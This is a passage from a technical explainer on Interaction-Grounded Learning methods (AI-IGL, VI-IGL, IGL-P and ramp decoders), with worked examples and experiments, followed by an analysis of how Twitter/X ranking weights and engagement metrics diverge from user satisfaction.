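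The third test is closer to the original motivation for IGL. A person imagines a seven, an eight or a nine, the system shows its guess, and the person notices whether it matches. The signals come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in the brain. The context is the scan taken while the person imagines the number. The feedback is a weighted average of two later signals from the same brain region, one for seeing the guess and one for judging it. The feedback therefore contains information about the action, and the 2021 method stays at the chance level of one in three. AI-IGL learns the task from 666 trials, but its accuracy falls by about 25 percentage points as the noise rises from 1% to 10%.

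The signals came from a simulator based on real fMRI data, however, and no one was scanned during the experiment. The experimenters built the feedback from perception and judgement only. In a real brain, activity from imagining the number might persist into the later scan, and the feedback would then depend on the context. The 2021 paper notes a similar problem with EEG, where successive signals are correlated. It suggests estimating the effect of the known conditions by regression, subtracting it, and learning from the remainder. The simulation shows that AI-IGL can separate a judgement from the action mixed into it, but it doesn't show that real recordings satisfy the method's assumption.

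### Enforcing the original assumption

VI-IGL, the information-based method from the previous section, keeps the 2021 assumption. Its objective is I(Y; X,A | R) − β·I(X,A; R), where R is the decoded reward. Hu and colleagues tested it with replies that sometimes depend on the learner's answer, so it is a possible alternative to AI-IGL.

VI-IGL also estimates its objective by comparing real pairs with shuffled ones. For two quantities U and V,

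I(U; V) = 1 + max over T of { E_real[T(u,v)] − E_shuffled[e^T(u,v)] }

where T is a neural network that learns to give high values to real pairs and low values to shuffled ones. If U and V are independent, the two kinds of pair look the same. The best T is then 0 everywhere, and the estimate is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Hu and colleagues omit the constant 1, since it does not affect which decoder wins.

For the first term, the algorithm pairs a context and action with feedback, and it must shuffle only among rounds with the same decoded reward. For the second term, it pairs a context and action with a decoded reward. Since the decoder returns a probability, the algorithm copies each round five times and draws a reward of 0 or 1 for each copy. Training alternates between improving the two estimating networks and adjusting the decoder to lower the objective.

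When replies depend on the answer, the decoder can be shown the context and action too, but it may then ignore the feedback, compute its reward from the context and action, and fit the noise. Hu and colleagues prove that, without noise, such a decoder can break conditional independence by at most β·(log 2 − I(Y;R)), where R is the true reward. With β = 10 in the digit game, this bound is about 3.7, but the quantity it limits can't exceed about 1.0, so the bound adds no constraint. In the test with 10% action-dependent noise, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 49.6% when the decoder also saw the context and action.

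VI-IGL therefore works best with a decoder that takes only the feedback as input, which limits how much action-dependent feedback it can handle. Its accuracy was 73.6% when 10% of replies depended on the action, 64.1% at 20% and 42.8% at 30%. These replies follow the same rule as those in AI-IGL's second digit game, where every reply depended on the answer and AI-IGL reached 83.6%. The two results are not directly comparable, since Hu and colleagues mixed two kinds of reply and tested only E2G as an alternative. Still, they suggest that VI-IGL is suitable when feedback occasionally depends on the action and AI-IGL when it regularly does. Hu and colleagues propose extending VI-IGL along the lines of AI-IGL.

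### Why feedback cannot depend on everything

Xie and colleagues show that no algorithm can succeed in general if feedback can depend on the context, the action and the reward in any way. In their counterexample, mentioned earlier, the feedback only repeats the context and the action, so it gives the learner no new information.

With replies of this kind, two versions of the digit game produce identical logs. In one version, the right answer is the digit in the picture, and in the other it is the next digit up. Any algorithm therefore learns the same policy in both. No answer is right in both versions, so the policy's two success rates add up to at most 100%.

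Assuming that random play is bad doesn't help here, since random guessing is right one time in ten in both versions. The learner can use that assumption to tell a decoder from its inversion, but here it would have to choose among many unrelated reward rules.

A navigation app would face this problem if it observed only the car's position and its drivers always obeyed. The starting point and the instruction would then determine each new position, whether or not the driver wanted to go that way. Feedback that depends on the system's action can still be useful, but only if the learner knows something that limits how the feedback can vary. For example, drivers may phrase their thanks differently in every town and after every turn, and an app that knew something about these differences could still learn from the thanks.

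The restrictions proposed so far differ in what feedback may depend on besides the reward. AI-IGL lets it depend on the action but not the user, while Maghakian and colleagues do the reverse.

| Feedback may depend on | Everyday case where this holds | Everyday case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only (2021 method, VI-IGL) | The owner of a smart speaker says "lovely" or "ugh" about everything it does | A driver says "next" after a bad song and "not again" after a wrong turn |
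| Reward and action (AI-IGL) | All unhappy customers of a shop send back clothes but ask for a refund on spoiled fruit | Some drivers complain about a wrong turn and others say nothing |
| Reward and context, including the user (Maghakian and colleagues) | One viewer rates everything she enjoys and another never rates anything | A viewer skips songs he dislikes but watches bad films to the end |

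## When each user reacts in their own way

AI-IGL lets a reaction depend on what the system did, but it still requires two drivers who dislike the same wrong turn to complain in the same way. Studies cited by Maghakian and colleagues show that real users differ. Older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones (Beel and colleagues, 2013), and men were more likely than women to leave dislikes on YouTube videos (Khan, 2017). Differences in how often users react do little harm on their own, since each user still clicks most on their favourite images. Reactions that mean opposite things for different users do more harm. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) gives the example of a dog that wags its tail with excitement at dinner and a cat that wags its tail in outrage at being served kibble. A decoder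 that receives only the wagging tail has to give both animals the same score.

Maghakian and colleagues therefore assume:

P(y | x, a, r) = P(y | x, r)

Feedback can now depend on the context, which includes the user, but not on the action. In the image service, each person must show enjoyment the same way for mountains as for cars, and likewise for indifference and dissatisfaction.

AI-IGL's approach doesn't carry over to this case. It learns a separate decoder for each action, so the natural counterpart would be a separate decoder for each context. *Provably Efficient Interaction-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, the published version of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' 2024 paper, points out that there could be infinitely many contexts. A visitor who comes once leaves only one reaction, with no others from that person to compare it with. The learner needs a way to interpret a single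 reaction using what it has learned from people with similar features.

### Guessing the action from the reaction

IGL-P, the method of Maghakian and colleagues, trains a model to predict which action the system took, given the context and the feedback. They call this *inverse kinematics*, after the robotics term for calculating a robot's movement from data such as the position of its arm.

The system already knows which image it showed, so it predicts the image only to measure how much the user's reaction helps. Suppose a user sees one of five images, picked at random, and we learn only how she reacted. If her reaction improves our guess about which image she saw, it carries information about the image. Under the assumption above, that information can only have come through the reward, because she reacts in the same way to everything she enjoys.

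Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let P(a|x) be the probability that the system takes action a before anyone reacts, called the *prior*. The *posterior* is the probability of a once we also know the feedback:

P(a|x,y) = P(a|x) · P(y|x,a) / P(y|x)

We can split P(y|x,a) according to the reward, as the sum over r of P(y|x,a,r) · P(r|x,a). The assumption lets us drop a from the first of these factors, which leaves P(y|x,r). Applying Bayes' rule again, P(y|x,r) / P(y|x) equals P(r|x,y) / P(r|x). The result is:

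P(a|x,y) = Σ_r P(r|x,y) · [ P(a|x) · P(r|x,a) / P(r|x) ]

The factor P(r|x,y) is the reward decoder, which gives the probability of each reward given this user's reaction. The term in square brackets is the share of occasions with reward r in which action a was taken.

The learner can estimate the left side by ordinary classification, with the logged action as the label. It also needs the two factors on the right, but different pairs of factors can give the same left side. Swapping the names of two rewards leaves the sum unchanged, and the names could be swapped for one user but not another. Rescaling one factor and adjusting the other to compensate also leaves the sum unchanged.

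Maghakian and colleagues rule out the rescaling by assuming that a user's reaction reveals her reward with certainty, so P(r|x,y) is always 0 or 1. They rule out the swap by assigning indifference a reward of 0 and assuming that actions chosen at random leave each user indifferent more than half the time.

### More than twice the prior

If decoding is perfect, only one term of the sum remains. After a reaction that expresses satisfaction, the posterior probability of an image is then simple to state: of all the times a randomly chosen image satisfies this user, it is the fraction in which that image was the one shown.

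Suppose five images satisfy one user with probabilities 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. These add up to 1.2, and the probabilities of indifference add up to 3.8.

| | Image 1 | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Posterior after a satisfied reaction | 0.8/1.2 = 0.67 | 0.1/1.2 = 0.08 |
| Posterior after an indifferent reaction | 0.2/3.8 = 0.05 | 0.9/3.8 = 0.24 |
| True average reward | 0.8 | 0.1 |
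| Decoded average reward | 0.8 | 0 |

IGL-P checks the posterior of the image that the system showed. If it is more than twice the prior (0.4 here), IGL-P infers that the reward was not 0. After an indifferent reaction, the posterior is always below this threshold, because it equals P(a|x) · P(r=0|x,a) / P(r=0|x), where the numerator is at most the prior and the denominator is more than one half.

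A satisfied reaction raises the posterior above the threshold only for some images. When image 1 pleases the user, its posterior is 0.67 and the decoder returns 1. When image 3 pleases her, she reacts the same way, but its posterior is only 0.08 and the decoder returns 0. The decoder therefore underestimates the four weaker images but gets the best one right. A policy that maximises the decoded reward shows image 1, which is the correct choice.

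Feedback triggers the detector only if its probability depends strongly on the action. AIhub simplifies this when it describes the learner as finding out which actions bring rarely observed feedback, because rarity alone isn't enough. If a user closes the app once a week whatever is on the screen, the event is rare but carries no information about the image, so the posterior stays at 0.2.

Decoding won't be perfect in practice, but the decoder can tolerate some noise. Suppose the same user clicks on 80% of the images she enjoys and, by accident, on 10% of the others. After a click, the posterior of image 1 is about 0.49, which is still above the threshold. If she accidentally clicks on 30% of the others, the posterior drops to 0.33, and the decoder returns 0 for every reaction, leaving the learner with nothing to learn from.

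The requirement that indifference be common matters more, because breaking it can reverse the result. Suppose a user enjoys almost everything, so that four images each satisfy her 90% of the time and a fifth only 10% of the time. When the fifth image doesn't satisfy her, its posterior is 0.9/1.3 = 0.69, so the decoder returns 1. When one of the others does satisfy her, its posterior is 0.9/3.7 = 0.24, so the decoder returns 0. The policy therefore learns to show her the one image she doesn't want. Millions of indifferent users elsewhere in the log don't prevent this, since the decoder interprets her reactions separately.

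The detector also fails if a reaction identifies the action through something other than the reward. Suppose a user leaves comments that name what is in the picture, such as "great car" or "boring car". Every comment identifies the image, so the posterior rises close to 1 whether she is praising or complaining, and the decoder classifies both as satisfaction. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback can depend on content. They suggest that a method might handle a limited dependence, but leave this to future work.

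### Learning from a policy that already works

The calculation assumes that the system picks images at random, but a real service runs the best policy it has, which is a serious problem for the detector. Suppose the policy shows the first user image 1 in 80% of rounds and each of the others in 5%. She is satisfied 66% of the time. After a satisfied reaction to image 1, the posterior is 0.97, only 1.2 times the prior of 0.8, so the decoder returns 0. After an indifferent reaction to image 2, the posterior is 0.13, or 2.6 times the prior of 0.05, so the decoder returns 1. These outputs would lead the policy to abandon its best image.

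Maghakian and colleagues correct for this with *importance weighting*, which makes a log from one policy resemble a log from another. When the action predictor trains on a round, it gives the round a weight of

1 / (K · P(a|x))

where K is the number of actions. A round with image 1 gets a weight of 1/(5 × 0.8) = 0.25, and a round with one of the others gets 1/(5 × 0.05) = 4. In the weighted log, every image makes up one fifth of the total, and the posteriors are those in the table above.

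IGL-P can therefore learn from existing logs, or from new rounds as they arrive. In the second case, each round goes as follows:

- The policy picks an image for the user, and the system records the reaction.
- The action predictor estimates the posterior of that image under random play, and the decoder compares it with 2/K.
- A standard contextual bandit algorithm receives the decoded reward as if it were the true one and updates the policy.
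- The predictor trains on the weighted round.

This avoids the separate phase of random play that the 2021 method needs, but the policy must still try every image occasionally. An image shown in one round out of a thousand gets a weight of 200, so its estimate depends on a few reactions.

### One hundred users and one hundred words

To test whether the method can handle users who give the same word opposite meanings, Maghakian and colleagues built a simulation from Covertype, a public dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land from map data. The learner sees the data for one plot and names a forest type. One of 100 simulated users then responds with one of 100 words. Half the users pick from 50 of the words when the answer is right and from the other 50 when it is wrong, and the remaining users do the reverse. The researchers compare this to the history of the word *terrific*,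 which once meant "inspiring terror". The learner knows which user is responding, but not that there are two groups or what any word means.

Across both groups of users, each word follows right answers as often as wrong ones, so any decoder that uses only the word has a separation of zero and can't succeed. Learning a separate decoder for each answer, as AI-IGL does, wouldn't help, because the two groups still contradict each other within every answer.

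The action predictor in this test represents each user and each word as a point in a plane. After training, the users formed two clearly separate clusters, and so did the words, so predicting the action was enough to reveal the two conventions. But the test was favourable in other ways, because the simulated users stuck to their convention and the learner could recognise each of them from one round to the next. For a new visitor, the learner would have to infer the convention from her other features, which works only if people with similar features express themselves in similar ways.

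### Why indifference needs its own state

The detector shows that a reaction is not indifferent, but not whether it is good or bad. With two reward states, anything other than 0 has to be 1, so the two-state decoder sometimes pursued negative reactions on the production data.

Maghakian and colleagues reproduced this failure in a simulated recommender whose users could click, like, dislike, skip or do nothing. The two-state version improved steadily when users were either satisfied or not. After the researchers split the unsatisfied users into indifferent and actively dissatisfied ones, the learner alternated between pursuing satisfaction and pursuing dissatisfaction.

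The three-state version adds a reward of −1 for dissatisfaction, along with an anchor. The designer names a "definitely negative" signal, which must never come from a satisfied user and must come from a dissatisfied user at least some of the time. The dislike button plays this role in the simulation, and the angry reaction does so in a test on Facebook news. Let λ be the share of dissatisfied reactions that carry the signal. The decoder returns:

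- 0 if the posterior is at most twice the prior
- −1/λ if the posterior is higher and the signal is present
- 1 if the posterior is higher and the signal is absent

The last line also applies to dissatisfied users who don't use the signal. In the simulation, dissatisfied users pressed "dislike" 20% of the time and skipped the image the other 80%. With λ at 0.2, each dislike counts as −5 and each of these skips as +1, so an image that annoys everyone averages 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2. The decoder gets the sign wrong four times out of five, but the average is negative, so the policy learns to avoid the image. In the experiment, the three-state version converged quickly and never pursued dissatisfaction. When dislikes were rarer, it took longer to converge but then performed well.

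The average of −0.2 has the right sign but is much weaker than the true reward of −1. Suppose an image satisfies 30% of users and annoys 60%, and all their reactions cross the threshold. Its true average reward is −0.3, but the decoded average is 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.18. The policy would choose it over an image that everyone ignores. Setting the signal's value to 1 − 2/λ, here −9, would bring the average for dissatisfied users to −1. Maghakian and colleagues treat λ as a setting for the designer to tune, so she can increase the penalty by choosing a smaller λ. To choose well, she has to know how many dissatisfied users stay silent.

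The decoder also uses a single λ for everyone, which conflicts with the idea that users express themselves differently. Suppose λ is 0.2, but one group of users presses "dislike" only 5% of the time when dissatisfied. An image that annoys them averages 0.05 × (−5) + 0.95 × 1 = 0.7, so the policy would favor images that annoy this group. If Khan's finding about YouTube reflects how people express dissatisfaction, rather than how often they feel it, women would be more exposed to this error than men. The simulation doesn't address this problem because it varied the dislike rate between runs, not between users in the same run.

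### Where to put the threshold

Maghakian and colleagues derived and tested the detector, but they didn't prove that it leads to a good policy. Zhang and colleagues proved that it does in 2024, for two reward states. They began by moving the threshold.

The rule of twice the prior misses some good actions. Suppose five images satisfy a user with probabilities 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. These add up to 1.6, so a satisfied reaction to one of the best images gives that image a posterior of 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. This is below 0.4, twice the prior of 0.2, so the decoder returns 0 for everything and the user appears indifferent to the images. In general, the rule detects success with the best image only if that image satisfies the user more than twice as often as a random one.

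Zhang and colleagues set the threshold using α, their limit on the sum of the K expected rewards, and θ, a lower limit on the expected reward of the best action. Two facts follow from the formula for the posterior:

- After an indifferent reaction, no action has a posterior above 1/(K − α).
- After a satisfied reaction to the best action, its posterior is at least θ/α.

The condition that θ exceeds α/(K − α) guarantees that θ/α is larger than the upper bound on indifferent reactions. With a threshold of θ/α, the decoder never classifies indifference as satisfaction and never misses a success of the best action. For the five images above, with α = 1.6 and θ = 0.6, indifferent reactions stay at or below 0.294 and the threshold is 0.375.

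As in the earlier example, the decoder may ignore successes of weaker actions. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is harmless, because the decoded return of any policy is at most its true value and the two are equal for the best policy. No other policy can therefore have a higher decoded return than the best one.

This argument doesn't extend to three reward states. An image looks worse than it is if the decoder misses some satisfaction, and better if it misses some dissatisfaction. The table shows five images under the rule of twice the prior, for a user who presses "dislike" whenever something annoys her (λ = 1).

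| Image | Satisfies her | Annoys her | True average reward | Decoded average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0% | 90% | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| C | 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D and E | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Image B provokes most of her dislikes, so when she dislikes image A, the posterior probability of A is only 0.3/1.2 = 0.25, and the decoder ignores the dislike. The policy then picks A, which she dislikes almost a third of the time, over C, which she never dislikes. All the stated assumptions hold here, since she is indifferent to random images 62% of the time. A designer could avoid the error by counting every dislike as negative, whatever the posterior.

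### A ramp instead of a cut-off

So far the posteriors have been exact, but in practice the learner estimates them from a finite log. With a hard threshold, a small error in the estimate can cause a large error in the decoded average. In the example with α = 1.6, the true posterior after a success of the best image equals the threshold, 0.375. If the estimate is 0.38, the decoder returns 1 for every success of that image, but if it is 0.37, the decoder returns 0 for every one and the decoded average drops from 0.6 to 0. More data brings the estimate closer to 0.375 but doesn't determine which side it falls on.

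Zhang and colleagues replace the cut-off with a ramp. Let σ be half the distance between the two bounds:

σ = ½ · (θ/α − 1/(K − α))

The decoder returns 0 if the posterior is below θ/α − σ, the midpoint between the bounds, and 1 if it is above θ/α. Between these two values, its output rises linearly. For the five images, σ is about 0.04, and the output rises from 0 at 0.335 to 1 at 0.375. An estimate of 0.37 now gives 0.88 instead of 0.

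The ramp is a *Lipschitz* function, which means its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Here the multiple is 1/σ, or about 25. With exact posteriors, the ramp, like the hard threshold at θ/α, never overestimates a reward and is right about the best action. Zhang and colleagues use the same ramp in their 2026 extension to sequences of actions. They make an exception for states where all actions are equally good, because the posterior there is 1/K whatever the reaction.

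### Two algorithms and their guarantees

Zhang and colleagues built two algorithms around the ramp. The off-policy one takes actions uniformly at random for 2N rounds. It uses N of these rounds to train the action predictor and the other N to find the policy with the highest decoded return. It then follows that policy for the remaining rounds.

The on-policy algorithm explores at random for only N rounds to train the action predictor. From then on, it keeps a running prediction of each action's decoded reward and updates it after every reaction. It balances trying actions against using the best one by *inverse-gap weighting*. An action whose predicted reward is lower than the leader's by some gap gets the probability

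1 / (K + γ · gap)

and the leader gets the rest. The number γ controls how strongly the algorithm favours the leader. With K = 10 and γ = 316, an action that trails by 0.05 gets a probability of about 4%, while one that trails by 0.5 gets 0.6%. The algorithm thus spends most of its exploration on close competitors.

For the off-policy algorithm, regret grows at most in proportion to

T^(2/3) · K^(2/3) · σ^(−2/3) · (log(M·T))^(1/3)

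where M counts the combinations of reward predictor and decoder that the learner considers. The exponent of T comes from the same trade-off as for E2G, the 2021 algorithm. The bound is four times as high with eight times as many actions. It also rises as the ramp becomes steeper. For the user with satisfaction rates of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, it is almost three times as high as for the user with one clear favourite, because σ is about 0.04 instead of 0.2. The on-policy bound adds the √T term mentioned earlier, which is usually smaller.

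Both guarantees require perfect decoding and a class of models that contains the true reward function and the true decoder. The designer must also supply α and θ before learning starts, since they determine where the ramp begins and ends. This is demanding because θ is a lower limit on how well the best action satisfies even the user who is hardest to please. A high α and a low θ are safer choices, but both bring the two bounds closer together and make the ramp steeper. If she moves them too far, the bounds meet and leave no room for a ramp.

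### The digit test

Zhang and colleagues tested both algorithms on another version of the digit game. A right answer gets a picture of the digit after the one in the image, and a wrong answer gets a picture of the digit before it, with zero following nine. If the image shows a seven, an eight means "right" and a six means "wrong", but if it shows a five, a six means "right". The reply depends on the context and the reward but not on the learner's answer, as the assumption requires.

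The interaction lasted 60,000 rounds, and N was 5,000. The table gives averages over four runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. The average reward covers the whole interaction, including exploration, and the accuracy is measured on 10,000 new images.

| Algorithm | Decoder | Average reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | Hard threshold | 0.614 (0.012) | 72.6% (1.5) |
| Off-policy | Ramp | 0.638 (0.042) | 75.9% (4.9) |
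| On-policy | Hard threshold | 0.718 (0.006) | 89.4% (4.0) |
| On-policy | Ramp | 0.740 (0.022) | 90.3% (3.7) |

The on-policy algorithm is clearly better, by more than 14 percentage points with the ramp and nearly 17 with the hard threshold. It keeps learning for 55,000 rounds after its exploration phase, while the off-policy algorithm fixes its policy after 10,000 rounds. The off-policy algorithm's longer exploration phase also lowers its average reward. Zhang and colleagues then tested only the on-policy algorithm on simulated chat feedback.

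The evidence for the ramp is weaker. Zhang and colleagues write that it improves on the hard threshold "by a clear margin", but its lead in accuracy is 0.9 points for the on-policy algorithm and 3.3 points for the off-policy one. With only four runs and results that vary this much, the standard error of each difference is around 2.6 points, so neither lead is distinguishable from chance. The ramp does best on the on-policy algorithm's average reward, where it leads by about two standard errors.

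A large difference would have been surprising in this game. Only one answer is right for each image, so the exact posterior of the learner's answer is 1 if it is right and 1/9 if it is wrong. The experimenters chose thresholds between 0.33 and 0.65, far from both values, so an estimate has to be badly off to fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The ramp should matter more when several actions satisfy a user about equally often, as in the example with two images at 0.6, because the exact posterior is then close to the threshold.

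The experimenters also had to tune the decoder, choosing the position and width of the ramp from 14 combinations. They knew the right answers, so they could have compared the candidates by accuracy. The operator of a real service would have to know α and θ in advance or ask users directly to check some of the decoded rewards.

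## How engagement and satisfaction came apart in recommender systems

An IGL learner has to infer what each reaction means. At large social networks, engineers usually set how many points a like, a reply or a complaint is worth, and the system shows people the posts with the highest predicted scores. Years of this practice have produced evidence about how well the points match what users want.

### How a feed is ranked

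In 2023, Twitter described its task as distilling roughly 500 million tweets a day down to the few that appear in each user's For You timeline. The software first gathers candidate posts. For each candidate, a model predicts how likely the user is to react in various ways, such as liking the post, replying to it or reporting it. The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

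score(x, a) = Σ_k w_k · P(reaction k | x, a)

Here x is the user, a is the post, and w_k is the weight that engineers set for reaction k. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top. Most major platforms use this kind of system, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

The weights act as a reward decoder. If a like earns 0.5 points and a reply earns 5, a user who does both produces a decoded reward of 5.5. A post's score is the average decoded reward the system expects from showing it to a given user. IGL learns the decoder from data, but here data only improves the predictions, and the weights stay at the values engineers chose. A reply earns the same number of points whether it is a thank-you or an insult, so a more accurate model only gets better at finding posts that provoke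 replies.

### Facebook's emoji reactions

According to a poster by Maghakian and colleagues, Facebook's 2016 formula gave a post 1 point for each like and 5 points for each love, haha, wow, sad or angry reaction. An angry reaction therefore counted as much in a post's favour as a love reaction.

In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour comments. Comments were still an ambiguous sign of satisfaction, because people comment both to congratulate each other and to quarrel. A formula that adds points for every comment gives both kinds the same score.

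### Why accounts of Twitter's weights disagree

Twitter published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. It put the weights in a separate file because it adjusts them often. Narayanan wrote in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this was the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula.

Several versions of the numbers have been published. One appears in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, and another in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. Social Media Today reproduced a third, which an outside reader of the code had posted on Twitter.

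| Reaction | NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics | Landian News | Social Media Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Retweet | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Reply | 27 | 13.5 | 1 |
| Reply that the author responds to | 75 | 75 | – |

Narayanan notes that Twitter updated the file once soon after the release, which probably explains why one source gives replies a weight of 27 and another gives 13.5. The list that gives likes a weight of 30 fits Landian News's description of some older weights, under which a like counted for more than a retweet. Twitter's engineers called those older weights a legacy of the years when Jack Dorsey ran the company.

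If the old and new weights applied to the same ranking step, a like went from counting 30 times as much as a reply to counting one twenty-seventh as much. An engineer can't determine from user behaviour alone which weighting is right.

The updated file also had penalties of 74 points for negative feedback, such as "not interested in this tweet", and 369 for a report. Narayanan welcomed the penalty for negative feedback because it lets users teach the system what they don't want. He also liked that the system apparently didn't use passive signals, such as pausing on a tweet while scrolling, because people stop to look at trashy content they would never share.

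The formula did include some passive signals, however. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports ten predicted reactions in the April 2023 version, including watching an embedded video and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

Twitter's code also multiplied a tweet's score by between two and four if its author subscribed to Twitter Blue, the company's paid service. This boost can't be justified by what readers want, because it reflected what Twitter was selling.

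### What X published in 2026

Twitter, renamed X in July 2023, did not update its published code until January 2026 (Social Media Today, *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*). Researchers interviewed for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) didn't think the January release would help anyone understand how X works. A larger release on 13 August included the working weights (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* confirms that this release contains the parameters for weighing signals, though X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

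The basic design is the same as in 2023. X's documentation describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's walk-through of the code, the model now makes about sixty predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. Each second of predicted viewing time adds 0.004, so X now also slightly rewards passive attention.

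To see how this works, take two invented posts, a holiday photo and a political jibe.

| Prediction | Photo | Points | Jibe | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 10% | 0.05 | 2% | 0.01 |
| Reply | 1% | 0.05 | 6% | 0.30 |
| Viewing time | 10 seconds | 0.04 | 20 seconds | 0.08 |
| Report | 0% | 0 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
| Total | | 0.14 | | 0.273 |

The jibe scores almost twice as high as the photo, even though the user is five times less likely to like it. The photo would overtake it only if the jibe's chance of being reported rose to about 1 in 940.

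JOPR notes that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, and that comments in the code say they also allow for how common each action is. Copying a link has 40 times the weight of a like, but if a user has a 4% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, both actions contribute 0.02 points. The large weight may reflect a judgement that copying a link is a better sign of value, or it may only make up for the action being rare. We can't tell which from the weight alone, so the ratio doesn't establish the claim in the title of Antipov's article that copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like.

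JOPR uses the same point to correct the popular claim that one report cancels out 468 likes, which comes from dividing 234 by 0.5. The formula uses the probability that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has already received.

After adding up a post's score, X also multiplies it by 0.625 if the post is its author's second in the feed and by 0.4375 if it is the third, so that one person doesn't fill the page. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. A reply to an original post counts for 20 points instead of 5 when the user and the author follow each other. These rules reflect the company's views about what makes a good feed, and they apply however the user reacts.

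The weights keep changing. Mick, in *X AI Algorithm Update*, used an AI model to read the later releases and found that the penalty for "not interested" had grown from 43.2 points in August to 55.72. He also puts a like at 0.708 points, so measured in likes, the penalty fell from about 86 to 79.

Mick also describes labels for posts that push people to reply, and says a labelled post gets no points for predicted replies. He couldn't confirm that the rule was active. If it is, it is the kind of fix we would expect from Goodhart's law. Once replies bring an audience, some people write posts to get replies, so a reply becomes a worse sign that anyone enjoyed the post.

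### Clicks on articles people dislike

Clickbait gets clicks by misleading readers. Maghakian and colleagues argue that people also click on content they know in advance they will dislike, and cite a 2018 study of online news reading by Lu and colleagues in which users clicked on articles that they strongly disliked "15% of the time".

The 15% figure could mean that 15% of all clicks go to disliked articles, in which case a click is still fairly good evidence of interest. It could also mean that users click on 15% of the disliked articles they see, in which case the reliability of a click depends on what is in the feed. Suppose a feed contains 80 articles that a reader dislikes and 20 that she likes, and she clicks on half of the ones she likes. She then clicks on 12 disliked articles and 10 liked ones, so most of her clicks are misleading.

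Measuring time on a page instead of clicks helps identify articles that don't live up to their headlines, because readers leave them quickly. But Kim and colleagues (2014), also cited by Maghakian and colleagues, found that the time people spend on a page depends heavily on its topic, readability and length. A reader can spend more time on a long, badly written page than on a short one that answers her question.

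YouTube replaced clicks with watch time as its main target in 2012, and later added surveys that ask viewers to rate what they watched. Videos with misleading thumbnails do badly on watch time because people stop watching them, but watch time doesn't identify videos that people finish and then regret watching.

### A user with two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that engagement and satisfaction can diverge even when a platform cares more about its users than about advertising revenue. In their model, the platform wants only to make users happy, but it judges their happiness by how long they stay.

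Their analogy is a party host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may wish someone would take the bowl away. Even a well-meaning host can't tell which, because the guest behaves the same way in both cases.

The model splits the user into an impulsive part, "system 1", and a reflective part, "system 2". The user sees one item after another. If an item hooks the impulsive part, she moves on to the next item without thinking about whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective part decides whether she stays. It also decides whether she visits the platform, based on her experience of what a visit is usually worth.

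Four quantities determine what happens:

- The *value* v̄ is what an item is worth to the reflective part, on average, while it is still interested.
- The *opportunity cost* W is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the same time. We can set it to 1.
- The *span* q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective part still wants more.
- The *moreishness* p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive part.

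A session has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective part has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each is worth v̄ − W after subtracting the cost of her time. In the second phase, the user would like to leave but continues for as long as each item hooks her. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W because she gets nothing from it. The expected session length T and net benefit S are therefore:

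E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If E[S] is negative, the user stays away and both are zero.

More moreishness makes sessions longer but reduces the benefit, while more span increases both, as long as v̄ is above W. The table shows these effects for a feed whose items are worth 1.5 each.

| Feed | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: q = 0.9, p = 0 | 10 | 5 |
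| Longer-lasting interest: q = 0.923, p = 0 | 13 | 6.5 |
| More moreish: q = 0.9, p = 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| Even more moreish: q = 0.9, p = 0.833 | 15 | 0 |

Platforms usually choose between designs with an *A/B test*, which gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares how they behave. Here, an A/B test on session length would show the same increase, from 10 items to 13, for the second and third feeds, even though one makes the user better off and the other takes away more than half of her benefit.

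If a platform kept increasing moreishness, sessions would grow to 15 items. Any further increase would make a visit worse than not visiting, so the user would stop coming. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who use a service heavily and suddenly delete their accounts. They prove that when moreishness is the only thing the platform can change, the setting with the longest sessions always gives the user zero benefit.

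An IGL decoder could make the same mistake. Suppose the feedback is whether the user continues to the next item, and some videos hook her far more often than others. The fact that she continued then reveals a lot about which video she saw, so IGL-P would treat it as satisfaction.

### When more engagement is good for users

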